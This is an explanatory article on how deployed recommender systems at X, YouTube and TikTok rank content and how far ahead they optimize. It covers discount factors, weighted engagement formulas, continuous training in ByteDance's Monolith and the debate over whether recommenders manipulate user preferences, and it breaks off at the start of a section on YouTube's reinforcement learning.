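# Myopic Click Prediction and Long-Horizon Reinforcement Learning in Deployed Recommender Systems

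## How a recommender chooses, and what its time horizon is

A recommender system is software that picks the few items a particular person will see from a very large stock. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) gives as examples the Facebook News Feed, the Twitter timeline, Google News and the YouTube homepage. Most recommenders rely on engagement, which is recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes, comments and return visits. They differ in how much of the future they take into account. One system may order videos by the chance of a click in the next few seconds, while another may use an estimate of everything the viewer will watch this week. An optimization process's horizon is how far into the future it counts outcomes, and a system is myopic if it chooses each item by its immediate outcome alone. Horizon matters to engineers because they want people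 to come back, and to critics because they suspect that a system with a long horizon would score higher on its objective by changing its users.

### One opening of the app

X (formerly Twitter) has published code for its "For You" feed, with documentation that lists the steps (X, 2026). When a user opens the feed, a server first fetches their recent likes, replies and other actions, along with the list of accounts they follow. It then gathers recent posts from those accounts, which are kept in a fast in-memory store, and uses two neural networks to find posts from the rest of X. One network turns the user's history into a list of numbers (an embedding), and the other does the same for every post. The server takes the posts whose embeddings best match the user's. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from blocked or muted accounts.

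Engineers call this stage candidate generation, and it exists to save computation. According to Google's course material on recommendation systems, YouTube's candidate generator reduces billions of videos to hundreds or thousands. The stage can be rough because, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), it only has to select items, not put them in order. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) already described one model for generating YouTube's candidates and a separate one for ranking them.

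The ranker scores the remaining candidates. At X it is a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. For each post, it predicts the probability that the user will take each of fifteen actions, including likes, replies, blocks and reports. A weighted sum of these probabilities gives the post's score. The ranker scores each post independently of the other candidates, which keeps scores consistent, but nothing at this stage stops one favourite author from filling the top of the feed.

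Recommenders therefore re-order the items after scoring them. X lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly, and other services boost fresh items or mix the topics. *Recommender Systems 101* (2025), a one-page guide from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, gives as a reason that a less varied feed may be more engaging in the short term but spoil the experience over a longer period. Re-ordering can thus serve a longer horizon than the model that produced the scores.

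In Google's description, the recommender shows the user about ten items. The user watches some and skips others, and the service logs both. Narayanan estimates that a person who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves records on more than half a million videos, assuming that videos average 20 seconds and the person skips half of them. Engineers retrain the ranker on such records, so at some later visit a slightly different model orders the feed.

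### Prediction and reinforcement learning

The usual way to build a ranker is supervised prediction. Each training example records a user, an item, the context, and what the user did. The model makes a prediction for each example, a loss function measures the error, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to reduce it. If the model gave a click a 10% chance and the user clicked, the adjustment raises the estimate for similar cases. The system chooses items only after training, when the server sorts the candidates by score. The predictor and the sorting rule together form a policy, the general term for a rule that maps what the system knows about a user to the items it shows.

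Companies care about revenue and about users who return, but Narayanan points out that they have no good way to trace the long-term effect of one post in one feed. They predict clicks and other engagement instead because these give feedback on every post and are a reasonable proxy, since a person who engages is more likely to come back. Engineers at Google and YouTube nevertheless regarded this short horizon as a limitation. In *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019) wrote that practical recommenders largely made myopic predictions, and that a system which modelled later effects could give up some engagement now, for instance to probe a user's interests, and gain more later.

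Reinforcement learning is the standard method for that kind of trade-off. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) defines its terms for recommenders. The state is the information the system has at a given moment, in the simplest case the sequence of items the user has interacted with. Ie and colleagues add demographics, declared interests, the time of day and the user's responses to earlier recommendations. An action is the recommendation of an item or a whole screenful of items. The reward is a number computed from the user's response, such as minutes watched. After each action the state changes, because the user now has a longer history and perhaps a different mood or taste, and the system chooses its next action from this new state.

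The learner looks for the policy with the largest expected total of rewards over the whole sequence. Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so the total to maximize is

G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward that directly follows the recommendation, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. With γ = 0 only r₀ survives, and the policy is myopic. As γ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones. Engineers who work on recommenders call the predicted total that follows from showing an item its long-term value, or LTV.

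### Two videos

Suppose a service has one slot to fill and two videos to choose from. Video A yields 10 minutes of watching today and 5 tomorrow. Video B yields 7 minutes today and 12 tomorrow. One step is one day, and we ignore everything after tomorrow.

| | Now | Tomorrow | Total with γ = 0 | Total with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 10 | 5 | 10 | 10 + 0.9 × 5 = 14.5 |
| Video B | 7 | 12 | 7 | 7 + 0.9 × 12 = 17.8 |

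The myopic system shows A, whose total is 10, compared with 7 for B. The system with γ = 0.9 shows B, whose total is 17.8, compared with 14.5 for A. The choice switches from A to B at γ = 3/7, or about 0.43, where the two totals are equal.

A discount factor means little unless we know how long a step is. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its weight. If a step is a day, the system gives substantial weight to rewards in the week after next. If a step is one short video, it gives little weight to anything beyond the next few minutes of the same session. A system described as "long-horizon" may therefore plan only half an hour ahead.

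The other caution is that the 12 minutes count the same regardless of why video B brings the viewer back. B may be the first lesson of a good course, or it may have given the viewer a taste for a genre that the service has in endless supply. The total is 17.8 in both cases, so an optimizer that counts only minutes chooses B.

A recommender's time horizon depends on which outcomes it counts, not on whether it uses reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning with γ = 0 is as myopic as any click predictor. Engineers can also train an ordinary supervised model to predict a long-term quantity, such as visits over the next month, and then sort by that prediction. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), a paper on systems that can change the preferences they serve, describes this use of supervised models as common in practice.

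### Where optimization happens

The two-video sum treats the recommender as one optimizer with one γ. But in a deployed service, engineers optimize when they fit the model, when they retrain it on data it helped to create, and when they choose among versions by experiment. Each of these processes can have a different horizon.

Fitting adjusts a model's parameters against a fixed log. Its horizon depends on what the training target measures. A model trained to predict today's minutes ranks A above B no matter how accurate it becomes, because its target doesn't include tomorrow's minutes.

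Retraining turns this single fit into a feedback loop. The log contains responses only to items that earlier versions of the model showed, from people who had already used those versions for weeks or years. If last month's feed drew viewers towards a certain kind of video, this month's training data contain more viewing of that kind, and the new model learns from it. Today's recommendations can therefore shape tomorrow's model even if no single round of training accounts for later effects. Whether the loop also gives the system a longer time horizon depends on what the model predicts. The 2024 paper on changing preferences argues that, under mild assumptions, a system that always shows the item with the best predicted long-term metric, and keeps retraining on the outcomes, ends up with the policy that reinforcement learning would have found.

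Experiments select among whole systems. In an A/B test, engineers give a new version to a random group of users, leave another group on the old one, and compare. The company keeps the version that does better on its north-star metric, the company-level measure by which it finally judges a change. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, a paper from Google about YouTube, write the relation between fitting and selection as a pair of nested problems:

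θ*(Φ) = the weights θ that minimize the training loss on the logs, given configuration Φ

Φ* = the configuration Φ that maximizes M(θ*(Φ)), within limits such as training cost

Here Φ covers the learning algorithm, network architecture and reward definition, and M is the north-star metric, which the company can observe only by deploying the trained model to users. The upper problem exists because a model may get steadily better at predicting a badly chosen reward while users grow less satisfied. In the YouTube system, the two levels also work on different timescales. The ranker uses reinforcement learning with a reward built from interactions within a session, whereas the signals used to decide on a launch take days or weeks to arrive. Human researchers used to do the upper-level search. Wang and colleagues give much of it to agents built on Google's Gemini language models. The agents propose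 changes, score them on logged data and pick candidates for live tests.

A longer horizon at the upper level does not by itself make that level more powerful. Optimization pressure, meaning how strongly a process pushes a system towards its target, also depends on how many alternatives the process searches and how much the target moves. Fitting tunes the ranker's weights against an enormous log, whereas an experiment compares a few finished versions. In the YouTube work, a typical proposal changes about ten lines of a model definition of about a thousand. Experiments are also limited in length, and Narayanan notes that companies usually cannot run an A/B test for six months because they change the product too often.

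### The dispute

A widely quoted version of the charge of manipulation comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell writes that content-selection algorithms on social media typically maximize the probability of a click, and that the way to do this is not to show people what they already like to click: "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable." He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he counts a resurgence of fascism among the consequences. The reply is that a click predictor does not plan. It is trained only to predict the next click and gets no credit for making the same person easier to predict next month, so it would show video A every time, whatever B might do to the viewer. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll,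 Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which Russell co-wrote, makes a narrower claim than his book, attributing direct incentives to manipulate users to systems trained by long-horizon optimization. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Russell's passage and raises a different doubt. Its author accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as he describes, but expects that with present algorithms any gain from changing people's preferences would be lost in noise and outweighed by the gain from showing them what they already want. The point about noise has some merit, since by Narayanan's figures users engage with less than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms. But the reply about planning covers only the click predictor, and a deployed service also retrains that predictor and selects among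 versions of it. The 2024 paper on changing preferences warns that it can be hard to establish whether such a system is truly myopic.

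## Ranking by predicted immediate responses

The click predictor in this dispute is simpler than the rankers that YouTube and X have described. Both companies train one neural network to predict several responses to the same item. X's weighted sum of these predictions has the general form

V = w₁·p₁ + w₂·p₂ + … + wₙ·pₙ

Each p is a prediction of how one viewer will respond to one item, such as the probability of a click, like or share, the expected minutes watched, or the expected answer to a survey question. Each w is a fixed weight that sets how much one unit of that response counts. TikTok's formula has the same form.

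The network passes the viewer's history, the item and the context through layers that all the predictions share, then produces a separate output for each response. Each row of the log supplies a label for every output, for example that the person clicked, watched for three minutes, and did not like or share the video. Training reduces the errors of all the outputs together. In this design, engineers set the weights w separately from training, so they can change how the feed ranks items without retraining the network.

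### Watch time from a logistic regression

A click alone does not show whether the viewer kept watching, so the YouTube ranker that Covington and Adams described in 2016 predicted expected watch time per impression (one showing of a video to one person). It used a modified form of logistic regression, the standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Logistic regression computes a number x from the inputs and converts it into a probability p such that the odds, p/(1 − p), equal eˣ. *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* explains that training examples normally count equally, but in YouTube's version a clicked impression counts in proportion to the time watched and an unclicked one counts as 1.

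To see what this does, take N impressions so alike that the model must give them all the same p. Viewers clicked on k of them and watched for T₁, …, Tₖ minutes, S minutes in all. The weighted loss is

L = −S·log p − (N − k)·log(1 − p)

It is smallest where its derivative is zero, which means S/p = (N − k)/(1 − p). Rearranging gives the odds, and dividing top and bottom by N brings in the expected watch time:

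p/(1 − p) = S/(N − k) = (S/N)/(1 − k/N) = E[T]/(1 − c)

E[T] is the average watch time per impression, counting unclicked impressions as zero, and c is the click rate. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (Zhan et al., 2022) puts YouTube's click rate at around 0.01. At that rate, the odds are about 1% larger than E[T]. The live system can output eˣ and sort by it.

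If 1,000 impressions lead to 10 clicks of 4 minutes each, the true average is 40/1,000 = 0.0400 minutes and the odds are 40/990 = 0.0404, so the approximation is good. If 500 impressions lead to clicks of 4 minutes instead, the true average is 2 minutes and the odds are 2,000/500 = 4, twice the true average. Because the error grows with the click rate, it also changes the order of the videos. In a feed where every video fills the screen and starts by itself, there are hardly any unclicked impressions to count in the denominator. *Tree based Progressive Regression Model for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-video Recommendation* (2023) notes that the method does not carry over directly to full-screen feeds and warns of severe bias from the weighting.

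Watch time is also an imperfect measure of interest. *Generate the browsing process for short-video recommendation* (2025) criticizes the 2016 method for assuming that watch time and interest are linearly related. A long video can collect more minutes than a short one that the viewer liked better, so Zhan and colleagues group videos by duration and predict how each viewing's watch time will rank within its group. This changes the measure of engagement but not the horizon. In both methods, the label is complete once the viewer stops watching the video, so it excludes anything they watch later.

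### Satisfaction and position at YouTube

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) describes a ranker that suggests videos to someone who is already watching one. It predicts engagement responses, such as clicks and how much the user engages with the recommended video, and satisfaction responses, such as likes and ratings. Kumthekar and colleagues reasoned that no single behaviour reflects a video's true value to the user, so they combined the predictions into a final utility score.

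The targets can conflict, since a lurid thumbnail may attract clicks from people who then dislike the video. If all the outputs depend on the same layers, improving predictions for one target can worsen them for another. YouTube's engineers therefore used several sub-networks, called experts, with a gate for each target that sets how much weight each expert gets. KDnuggets' *How YouTube is Recommending Your Next Video* (2019) explains that weakly correlated targets disrupt training less in this design than in a network with one fully shared base.

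"Satisfaction" here means what people report or signal about a video, usually soon after they see it. A service can also ask a small sample of viewers whether a video was worth their time, train one of the model's outputs on their answers, and then predict the answer for every viewer and candidate video. This can protect users from videos they would watch and regret. Satisfaction targets change which immediate responses the ranking uses, but a model that predicts what someone will say about a video that evening is as myopic as one that predicts a click.

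The ranking system in the same YouTube paper corrects for position. People click on the first item in a list partly because it comes first. If viewers click a certain video 4% of the time in the top slot and 2% of the time in the eighth, a ranker trained mostly on data from when it was in the top slot will overrate it and keep it there. YouTube added a second, much smaller network that receives only simple features such as the slot and the viewer's device. Training fits the combined output of both networks to the recorded clicks. Because different videos appear in the same slot, the small network can learn the slot's effect, and the main network learns the rest of what predicts clicks. Candidates have no slots yet when they are being ranked, so only the main network can distinguish them. Kumthekar and colleagues point out that they could learn the correction from ordinary logs, without showing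 people videos in random order.

YouTube kept the general design for some time. *Improving Training Stability for Multitask Ranking Models in Recommender Systems* (2023) still described a ranker with several targets, and it addressed the problem that larger models sometimes failed to train.

### One post's score on X

YouTube has not published its weights, but X has published its own twice. The ranker released in 2023, when the company was still called Twitter, made fifteen predictions for each post. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reported that a reply counted 27 times as much as a retweet, a reply that the post's author then responded to 75 times as much, and a like half as much. The company soon revised the weights. Social Media Today lists a reply at 13.5, and Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm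 Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives −74 for negative feedback and −369 for a report.

In January 2026 X published a replacement, a transformer adapted from Grok-1, a language model made by its sister company xAI (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026). X's engineers wrote that they had removed every hand-engineered feature, according to *X just open sourced its algorithm*. They kept the hand-set weights, however, and X released these on 13 August 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), lists the main ones. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a company blog post whose author reviewed the code with AI's help, gives matching figures and counts about sixty predictions, compared with the fifteen in X's earlier documentation.

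The table below uses the August weights to score one post for one viewer. The predictions are invented, and the table leaves out most of the sixty terms.

| Response | Weight | Prediction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Repost | 1 | 0.4% | 0.004 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.6% | 0.030 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.05% | 0.010 |
| Open the post | 0.4 | 5% | 0.020 |
| Time spent on the post | 0.004 per second | 10 seconds | 0.040 |
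| Choose "not interested" | −43.2 | 0.03% | −0.013 |
| Report | −234 | 0.002% | −0.005 |
| **Score** | | | **0.106** |

The viewer is almost seven times as likely to like the post as to reply to it, but the reply contributes more to the score. The report contributes very little despite its enormous weight, because each weight is multiplied by the probability that this particular viewer will act, and a report is on average over a thousand times less likely than a like. X's engineers added this explanation, which Antipov summarises, after people divided 234 by 0.5 soon after the release and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. If the predicted chance of a report rises from 0.002% to 0.05%, however, the post's score falls just below zero, and the system then compresses that score into a narrow band below all positive scores.

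X adjusts the scores further before it builds the feed. If the viewer doesn't follow the author, it multiplies the score by 0.75, which here gives 0.080. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%. X can also move one post with fewer than 1,000 impressions, from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, up to around fifteenth or sixteenth place. Engineers wrote this last rule by hand to serve a longer-term purpose, since it gives up some predicted engagement now and may provide information about an unfamiliar post.

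Outsiders can now calculate a score from a set of predictions, but they cannot reproduce the predictions that X makes for a real person. X's head of product, Keith Coleman, told TechCrunch that people can run the ranker themselves, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Antipov specifies that X supplied synthetic data and reduced configurations for this. An anonymous guide to the release, *What's missing* (2026), lists the live ranker's trained parameters among the omissions. Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* (2026) reports that X also withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, because it feared that spammers would learn to evade them. The missing data may matter most. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*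 argues that models with the same training data but different algorithms will generally behave more alike than models with the same algorithm but different data. Outsiders also cannot verify that X's servers use the published numbers.

### Who sets the weights, and for what

People at X have changed the weight that the feed's ranking formula gives to replies. *Value misalignment of X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, a 2026 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, used a browser extension to record the feeds of 715 American users, who also completed a questionnaire about their values. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reports that the ranker was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's stated values. Ziv Epstein, one of the researchers, connected this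 with replies, which make up less than 7% of interactions but carry much more weight than likes. People reply to posts that anger them, the model learns to predict those replies, and the weighted sum moves similar posts up. The study supports this explanation but did not vary the reply weight, so it does not isolate the weight's effect.

Nikita Bier, whom Engadget calls X's former head of product, accepted the diagnosis, writing in August 2026 that the reply predictor had been the largest source of ragebait. He said that in July the company had given it a "15x boost" for posts by friends. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes a smaller change. If the viewer and the author follow each other and the post is original, X adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5, quadrupling it. This would raise the score in the example above from 0.106 to 0.196. Bier claimed that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude,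 but Engadget's reporter saw no such improvement in their own feed.

Staff at X judged that the feed was producing a bad result and changed a weight until friends' posts could compete with ragebait, without having to teach the model what ragebait is. Weights can serve aims that the individual predictions don't represent. X's weights partly compensate for how rare each action is, but rarity doesn't explain why a company wants users to copy links. Copied links might bring in new users, or they might be a sign that someone values the service and will return. Companies usually use A/B tests to decide how to weight such actions.

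Engineers can therefore build a longer-term aim into a ranker that remains myopic. In the earlier example, video A yields 10 minutes today and video B yields 7, but B brings the viewer back tomorrow. Suppose viewers save A with a probability of 2% and B with a probability of 20%. The engineers have noticed that people who save a video tend to watch more later, so they give each save a weight of 20 minutes. A now scores 10 + 0.02 × 20 = 10.4 and B scores 7 + 0.2 × 20 = 11, so the ranker shows B without making any prediction about tomorrow.

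This is a crude way to look ahead. Every save counts as the same 20 minutes, even if the viewer saves many videos and never watches them. The engineers may also have mistaken a correlation for an effect, because keen users save more and return more. And a few dozen weights shared by all users leave little room to search for a strategy that would change a particular person. But the predictions are specific to each user, so X's ranker could find the posts that made each user angry enough to reply without optimizing for how that user would change over time.

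X surveys some users. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, its 2026 code places a survey twelfth in the feed when one appears, but Antipov's list of the main weights contains no term for the answers. Even if X did train on the answers, we could infer little about the ranker's time horizon from how long they took to collect, because a survey sent the next morning can still be about a single video.

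Whether a system plans does not depend on how long a period its labels cover. A like takes seconds, and one of the 2023 predictions was whether the user would open a conversation and stay for at least two minutes. A label that covers a whole session or a week of visits lengthens the horizon, but a ranker that sorts by such a prediction still does not plan, because it does not consider what the system itself will show next. Suppose a difficult first lecture is worth recommending only if the second lecture follows. If the old system never recommended the second, the logs will show poor results in the weeks after the first, and a ranker trained on them will avoid the first lecture. A system that plans could choose the first lecture in order to show the second afterwards. It could do so even if each of its rewards were a response that arrives within seconds, since reinforcement learning adds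 up rewards over many steps.

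## TikTok's scoring formula and continuous training

TikTok's formula is public only because of a leak. In December 2021 Ben Smith of the New York Times reported on an internal document titled "TikTok Algo 101", which Popular Science's *A look inside TikTok's seemingly all-knowing algorithm* traces to TikTok's engineering team in Beijing. Gizmodo Australia reprinted the formula:

score = P_like·V_like + P_comment·V_comment + E_playtime·V_playtime + P_play·V_play

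The engineers wrote that the system scores all videos with this equation, which they called "highly simplified", and returns those with the highest scores. Smith's report did not define the terms, so their meaning has to be inferred. Gizmodo's writer took them to include the number of likes and comments a video already has. *What makes TikTok tick*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, instead describes P and E as predictions of what one viewer will do, and V as the value that the company places on each action. This second reading is more plausible because it matches the rankers at YouTube and X, and because a formula built on past likes would give every viewer the same order.

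On this reading the formula is myopic, since every term concerns a viewer's response to a single video. It shows little else without the values of V, which Smith's report did not include. Suppose the model predicts 15 seconds of viewing and a 5% chance of a like for one video, and 40 seconds and a 1% chance for another. If each second counts as 1, the first video scores higher only if a like counts for more than 625, equivalent to over ten minutes of viewing.

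The document's goals are longer-term than its formula. TechRadar's *TikTok secret algorithm is a big 'Duh!'* reports that TikTok prioritizes retention and time spent, and RouteNote's *TikTok Recommendation Algorithm Explained* lists four aims: "user value", "long-term user value", "creator value" and "platform value". Yet the formula has no term for whether the viewer will come back. The engineers may have set the values of V to favour actions that tend to precede a return visit, but that is a guess. The Verge Today's *Tiktok algorithm explained leak how it works* (2021) quotes them as writing that a user who keeps getting the same kind of video "would quickly get bored and close the app". The app might therefore insert a "forced recommendation" of something new, which, like X's rule for little-known authors, is a hand-written correction to a short-sighted score.

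Julian McAuley, a computer scientist who reviewed the document for the Times, called the design "totally reasonable, but traditional stuff". In an email reproduced in FlowingData's *TikTok algorithms work because of a lot of data* (2021), he attributed TikTok's advantage to the volume of its data and to users who are happy to let an algorithm choose for them.

### Other evidence about the objective

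TikTok's own public explanation, published in June 2020 and summarised by Tech Brew (2020), is vaguer than the leak. It gives a rough order of importance among signals but no weights. Finishing a video, sharing it or following its creator counts as a strong signal of interest, while the viewer's device, language and country are weak signals. TikTok first shows a new video to a small group and widens the audience if they respond well.

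OPB's *Shocking revelations about teens in redacted TikTok documents* (2024) describes internal documents that Kentucky's investigators read in litigation against TikTok. In them, TikTok put the amount of viewing that forms a habit at 260 videos. The investigators concluded that an average user could become addicted in under 35 minutes, which assumes about eight seconds per video and treats a habit as an addiction. The number shows that TikTok's staff studied repeated use, but not that the ranker predicts it. The investigators also found that staff had changed the algorithm to show fewer people whom the company considered unattractive. If so, the leaked formula omits at least one consideration that affected the feed.

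A sealed document from 2023 gives the clearest view of how TikTok judged changes to its feed. *Senators demand answers from TikTok About 'depraved' experiment* (Carville, 2026) reports that TikTok withheld a safeguard against clusters of harmful videos from 10% of its American users, about 15 million people. The Next Web explains that this was a "backtest", in which a company keeps some users on the old version to measure the effect of the new one. TikTok's staff described the decision as a balance between safety and the ability to measure the effect on daily active users and "core metrics". The document reviews the account of a 16-year-old in the control group, who died by suicide in February 2022. According to a letter to TikTok from US senators Blackburn and Blumenthal (2026), the reviewers found themes such as sadness or personal struggles in 73% of the 7,563 videos he saw in his last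 two weeks. These figures cover one account, so they cannot show how much the safeguard would have changed his feed. The reference to daily active users shows that TikTok cared about return visits when it evaluated a change, regardless of what its ranker predicted. The senators asked the company to name every metric it had used, including retention and return rate.

In February 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) listed the "highly personalised recommender system" among TikTok's addictive features, alongside infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications. The Commission also preliminarily found that TikTok had disregarded important indicators of compulsive use, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). DW reports that the Commission wants TikTok to introduce effective screen-time breaks and adapt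 the recommender. TikTok called the findings "categorically false", according to Lexology Pro's *TikTok to challenge "categorically false" DSA addictive design findings* (2026). The findings do not establish how far ahead TikTok's system optimizes, because a ranker that optimizes only for the next video could be as addictive as one that optimizes over the next month.

### The American version

A separate company has run TikTok in the United States since January 2026, after a 2024 law required ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to give up control there. Jacobs reports in *TikTok's long-running US saga ends with a deal that averts a ban* that ByteDance keeps 19.9% of the new joint venture and leases it the recommendation algorithm, which the venture retrains only on American data. According to an announcement on the website of Silver Lake, one of the investors, the algorithm will be hosted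 in Oracle's American cloud.

Sources disagree about how separate the two versions have become. The Justice Department's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), an opinion issued in July, concludes that ByteDance did not develop the present American version, because the venture is "retraining, testing, and updating" the algorithm. The department's lawyers took this description from a letter by the venture's general counsel. The petitioners in *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026), two investors in TikTok's competitors and an anonymous former employee, alleged in March that the companies still share machine-learning models and staff, and that the venture has too few engineers to run the app without ByteDance. The petitioners have a stake in the case. Their claims are compatible with the venture's account, since a company can retrain a model on its own data without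 having written it or being able to maintain it alone.

Retraining does not by itself change the scoring formula or the values of V, and the Justice Department's opinion describes no new objective. The American feed may still diverge from the feed in other countries because its model now learns from different data.

Inspecting the source code would give only a partial answer. Senator Ed Markey pointed out in his *Letter to TikTok USDS* that it delays updates to search the code thoroughly for manipulation. The code also doesn't contain what the model has learned. Ruofan Ding, who worked on TikTok's recommendation engine from 2020 to 2024, called such algorithms a "black box" in a report that MyJoyOnline carried.

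### How Monolith trains on a stream

In *Monolith*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022), engineers at ByteDance, describe a system that continuously retrains a ranker. They say the company uses it in BytePlus Recommend, a ByteDance product for other businesses. They do not name TikTok, but it is reasonable to infer that TikTok trains in a similar way, because they give short-video ranking as a typical use and tested a production model with a separate part for each kind of user behaviour, which TikTok's formula would need.

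A ranker of this kind stores an embedding for every user and every video in a large table. The number of users and videos keeps growing, but the standard software of the time gave the table a fixed size. The common solution was a hash function, which turns any ID into a row number but assigns some IDs to the same row. If a chess fan and a football fan share a row, each training example from one also changes the other's embedding.

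Monolith uses cuckoo hashing to give each ID its own row. The system keeps two tables, each with its own hash function, so an ID has one possible place in each table and a lookup checks at most two places. If a new ID's place is occupied, the system puts the new ID there and moves the previous occupant to its alternative place in the other table. If that place is also occupied, the system moves that occupant in turn, and continues until every ID has a row. If the moves form a cycle, the system rebuilds the tables.

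To test whether shared rows reduce accuracy, Liu and colleagues trained a model on MovieLens, a public set of 25 million film ratings. In one version they made some IDs share rows, with collision rates of 7.73% for users and 2.86% for films. The version without collisions was more accurate from the first pass through the data. Removing collisions also improved a live production model, which had previously built each embedding by adding two shared pieces.

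Storing an embedding for every ID would soon exhaust the memory, so Monolith adds an ID only after it has appeared a certain number of times and deletes it after a period of inactivity. A new video therefore has no embedding of its own at first, and the ranker has to score it using its other features.

Training also needs examples that pair the features of a request, such as the user and the video, with the user's action. The server logs the features when it handles the request, and the action arrives later through a separate queue. A program called the joiner matches the two by a key unique to the request. It keeps recent features in memory and older ones on disk, since someone may buy a product days after seeing it.

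Most examples are negative, meaning the user saw the item and did nothing. Monolith trains on only a sample of these, which would make its predictions too high, so it corrects the odds when it serves recommendations. Suppose 1% of impressions lead to a click and the system keeps one in ten negatives. From 1,000 impressions, the model trains on 10 clicks and 99 negatives, and it learns a click rate of about 9.2%. Multiplying the learned odds, 10/99, by one tenth gives odds of 10/990, which correspond to the original 1% click rate.

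The training machines read the finished examples straight from the stream and update their own copy of the model. The serving machines, which rank items for users, hold another copy. The whole model takes up several terabytes, too much to copy frequently, so every few minutes Monolith copies only the embeddings that have changed since the last transfer. In Liu and colleagues' example, 100,000 changed embeddings of 1,024 numbers each come to about 400 megabytes. The shared network that turns embeddings into predictions changes more slowly, and the system copies it once a day, when traffic is low. The serving machines therefore get new information about particular users and videos within minutes, but the network they use to combine it can be up to a day old.

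### What faster updates gained

Liu and colleagues first simulated different copying intervals on seven days of public ad-click data from the advertising company Criteo. They trained a model on the first five days and split the other two into 10, 50 or 100 consecutive pieces. The model predicted the clicks in each piece before training on it. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the model scores a random clicked ad above a random unclicked one, where guessing would give 50%.

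| Copying interval | AUC with continuous training | AUC with batch training only |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66% | 79.42% |
| 1 hour | 79.78% | 79.44% |
| 30 minutes | 79.80% | 79.43% |

Continuous training helped at every copying interval tested, but copying every five hours already gave about two thirds of the largest gain. Shortening the interval from one hour to 30 minutes added only 0.02 points. The simulation did not test the minute-level copying that ByteDance uses in production.

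In the live test, on one of ByteDance's advertising models, continuous training improved AUC over batch training by 14.0% to 18.1% on each of seven days, compared with a best gain of about half a percent in the simulation. Liu and colleagues do not report how old the batch-trained model was, so we cannot tell how much of the larger gain came from frequent updates and how much from comparison with an outdated model. Both tests also concern advertisements, and AUC measures how well a model ranks immediate responses, so neither test shows that people watched longer or came back more often.

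Another finding suggests that the system doesn't need all of this freshness. ByteDance backs up the training machines only once a day, so a machine that fails loses up to a day of learning. With 1,000 machines and a daily failure rate of 0.01%, one fails about every ten days. If the service has 15 million daily users, each failure erases a day's feedback from about 15,000 of them. The engineers were surprised to see almost no loss of quality.

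### Speed and horizon

Suppose a viewer who usually watches football switches to chess videos. A ranker retrained nightly can still respond immediately if it takes the viewer's recent history as input, as X's does. Continuous training gives the feed a second way to adapt, because it also updates the embeddings of the viewer and the chess videos within minutes. An observer who sees the feed adapt quickly cannot tell which mechanism caused the change.

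Neither route extends the system's horizon. A model trained to predict today's watch time gives a video no credit for tomorrow's viewing, however recently its parameters were updated.

A system could also combine fast updates with a long horizon. The joiner could hold each recommendation's features for a week, then label them by whether the user had returned. The model would still learn every minute, but from recommendations made a week earlier. It would lose much of the freshness that continuous training is meant to provide, so engineers who want a model to keep up with the evening's trends have a reason to prefer labels that arrive in seconds.

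Continuous training shortens each turn of the feedback loop. Daily retraining allows one turn a day, while copying parameters every minute allows up to 1,440, so a year's worth of daily turns can fit into about six hours. Each of these shorter turns uses far less data and changes the model less, and a given viewer takes part only while using the app, but the loop can still run many times in one sitting. Someone in a low mood who lingers on two sad videos may get more of them, linger again, and push the embedding further in the same direction that same evening. If the viewer skips the next few instead, those skips can correct the model just as quickly.

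Continuous training also changes what an A/B test measures. A ranker can update about ten thousand times during a one-week test, so the company is comparing two models that both keep changing in response to their users.

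## Reinforcement learning in YouTube's ranking

Unlike ByteDance's engineers, who made their models learn faster, YouTube's engineers tried to make theirs account for longer-term effects by changing what the models learn to maximize. Since 2018 they have published several designs that credit a recommendation with viewing that comes after the recommended video. The first applied to candidate generation, the rough stage that produces a shortlist, and the later ones to the ranker.

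### Learning from what followed

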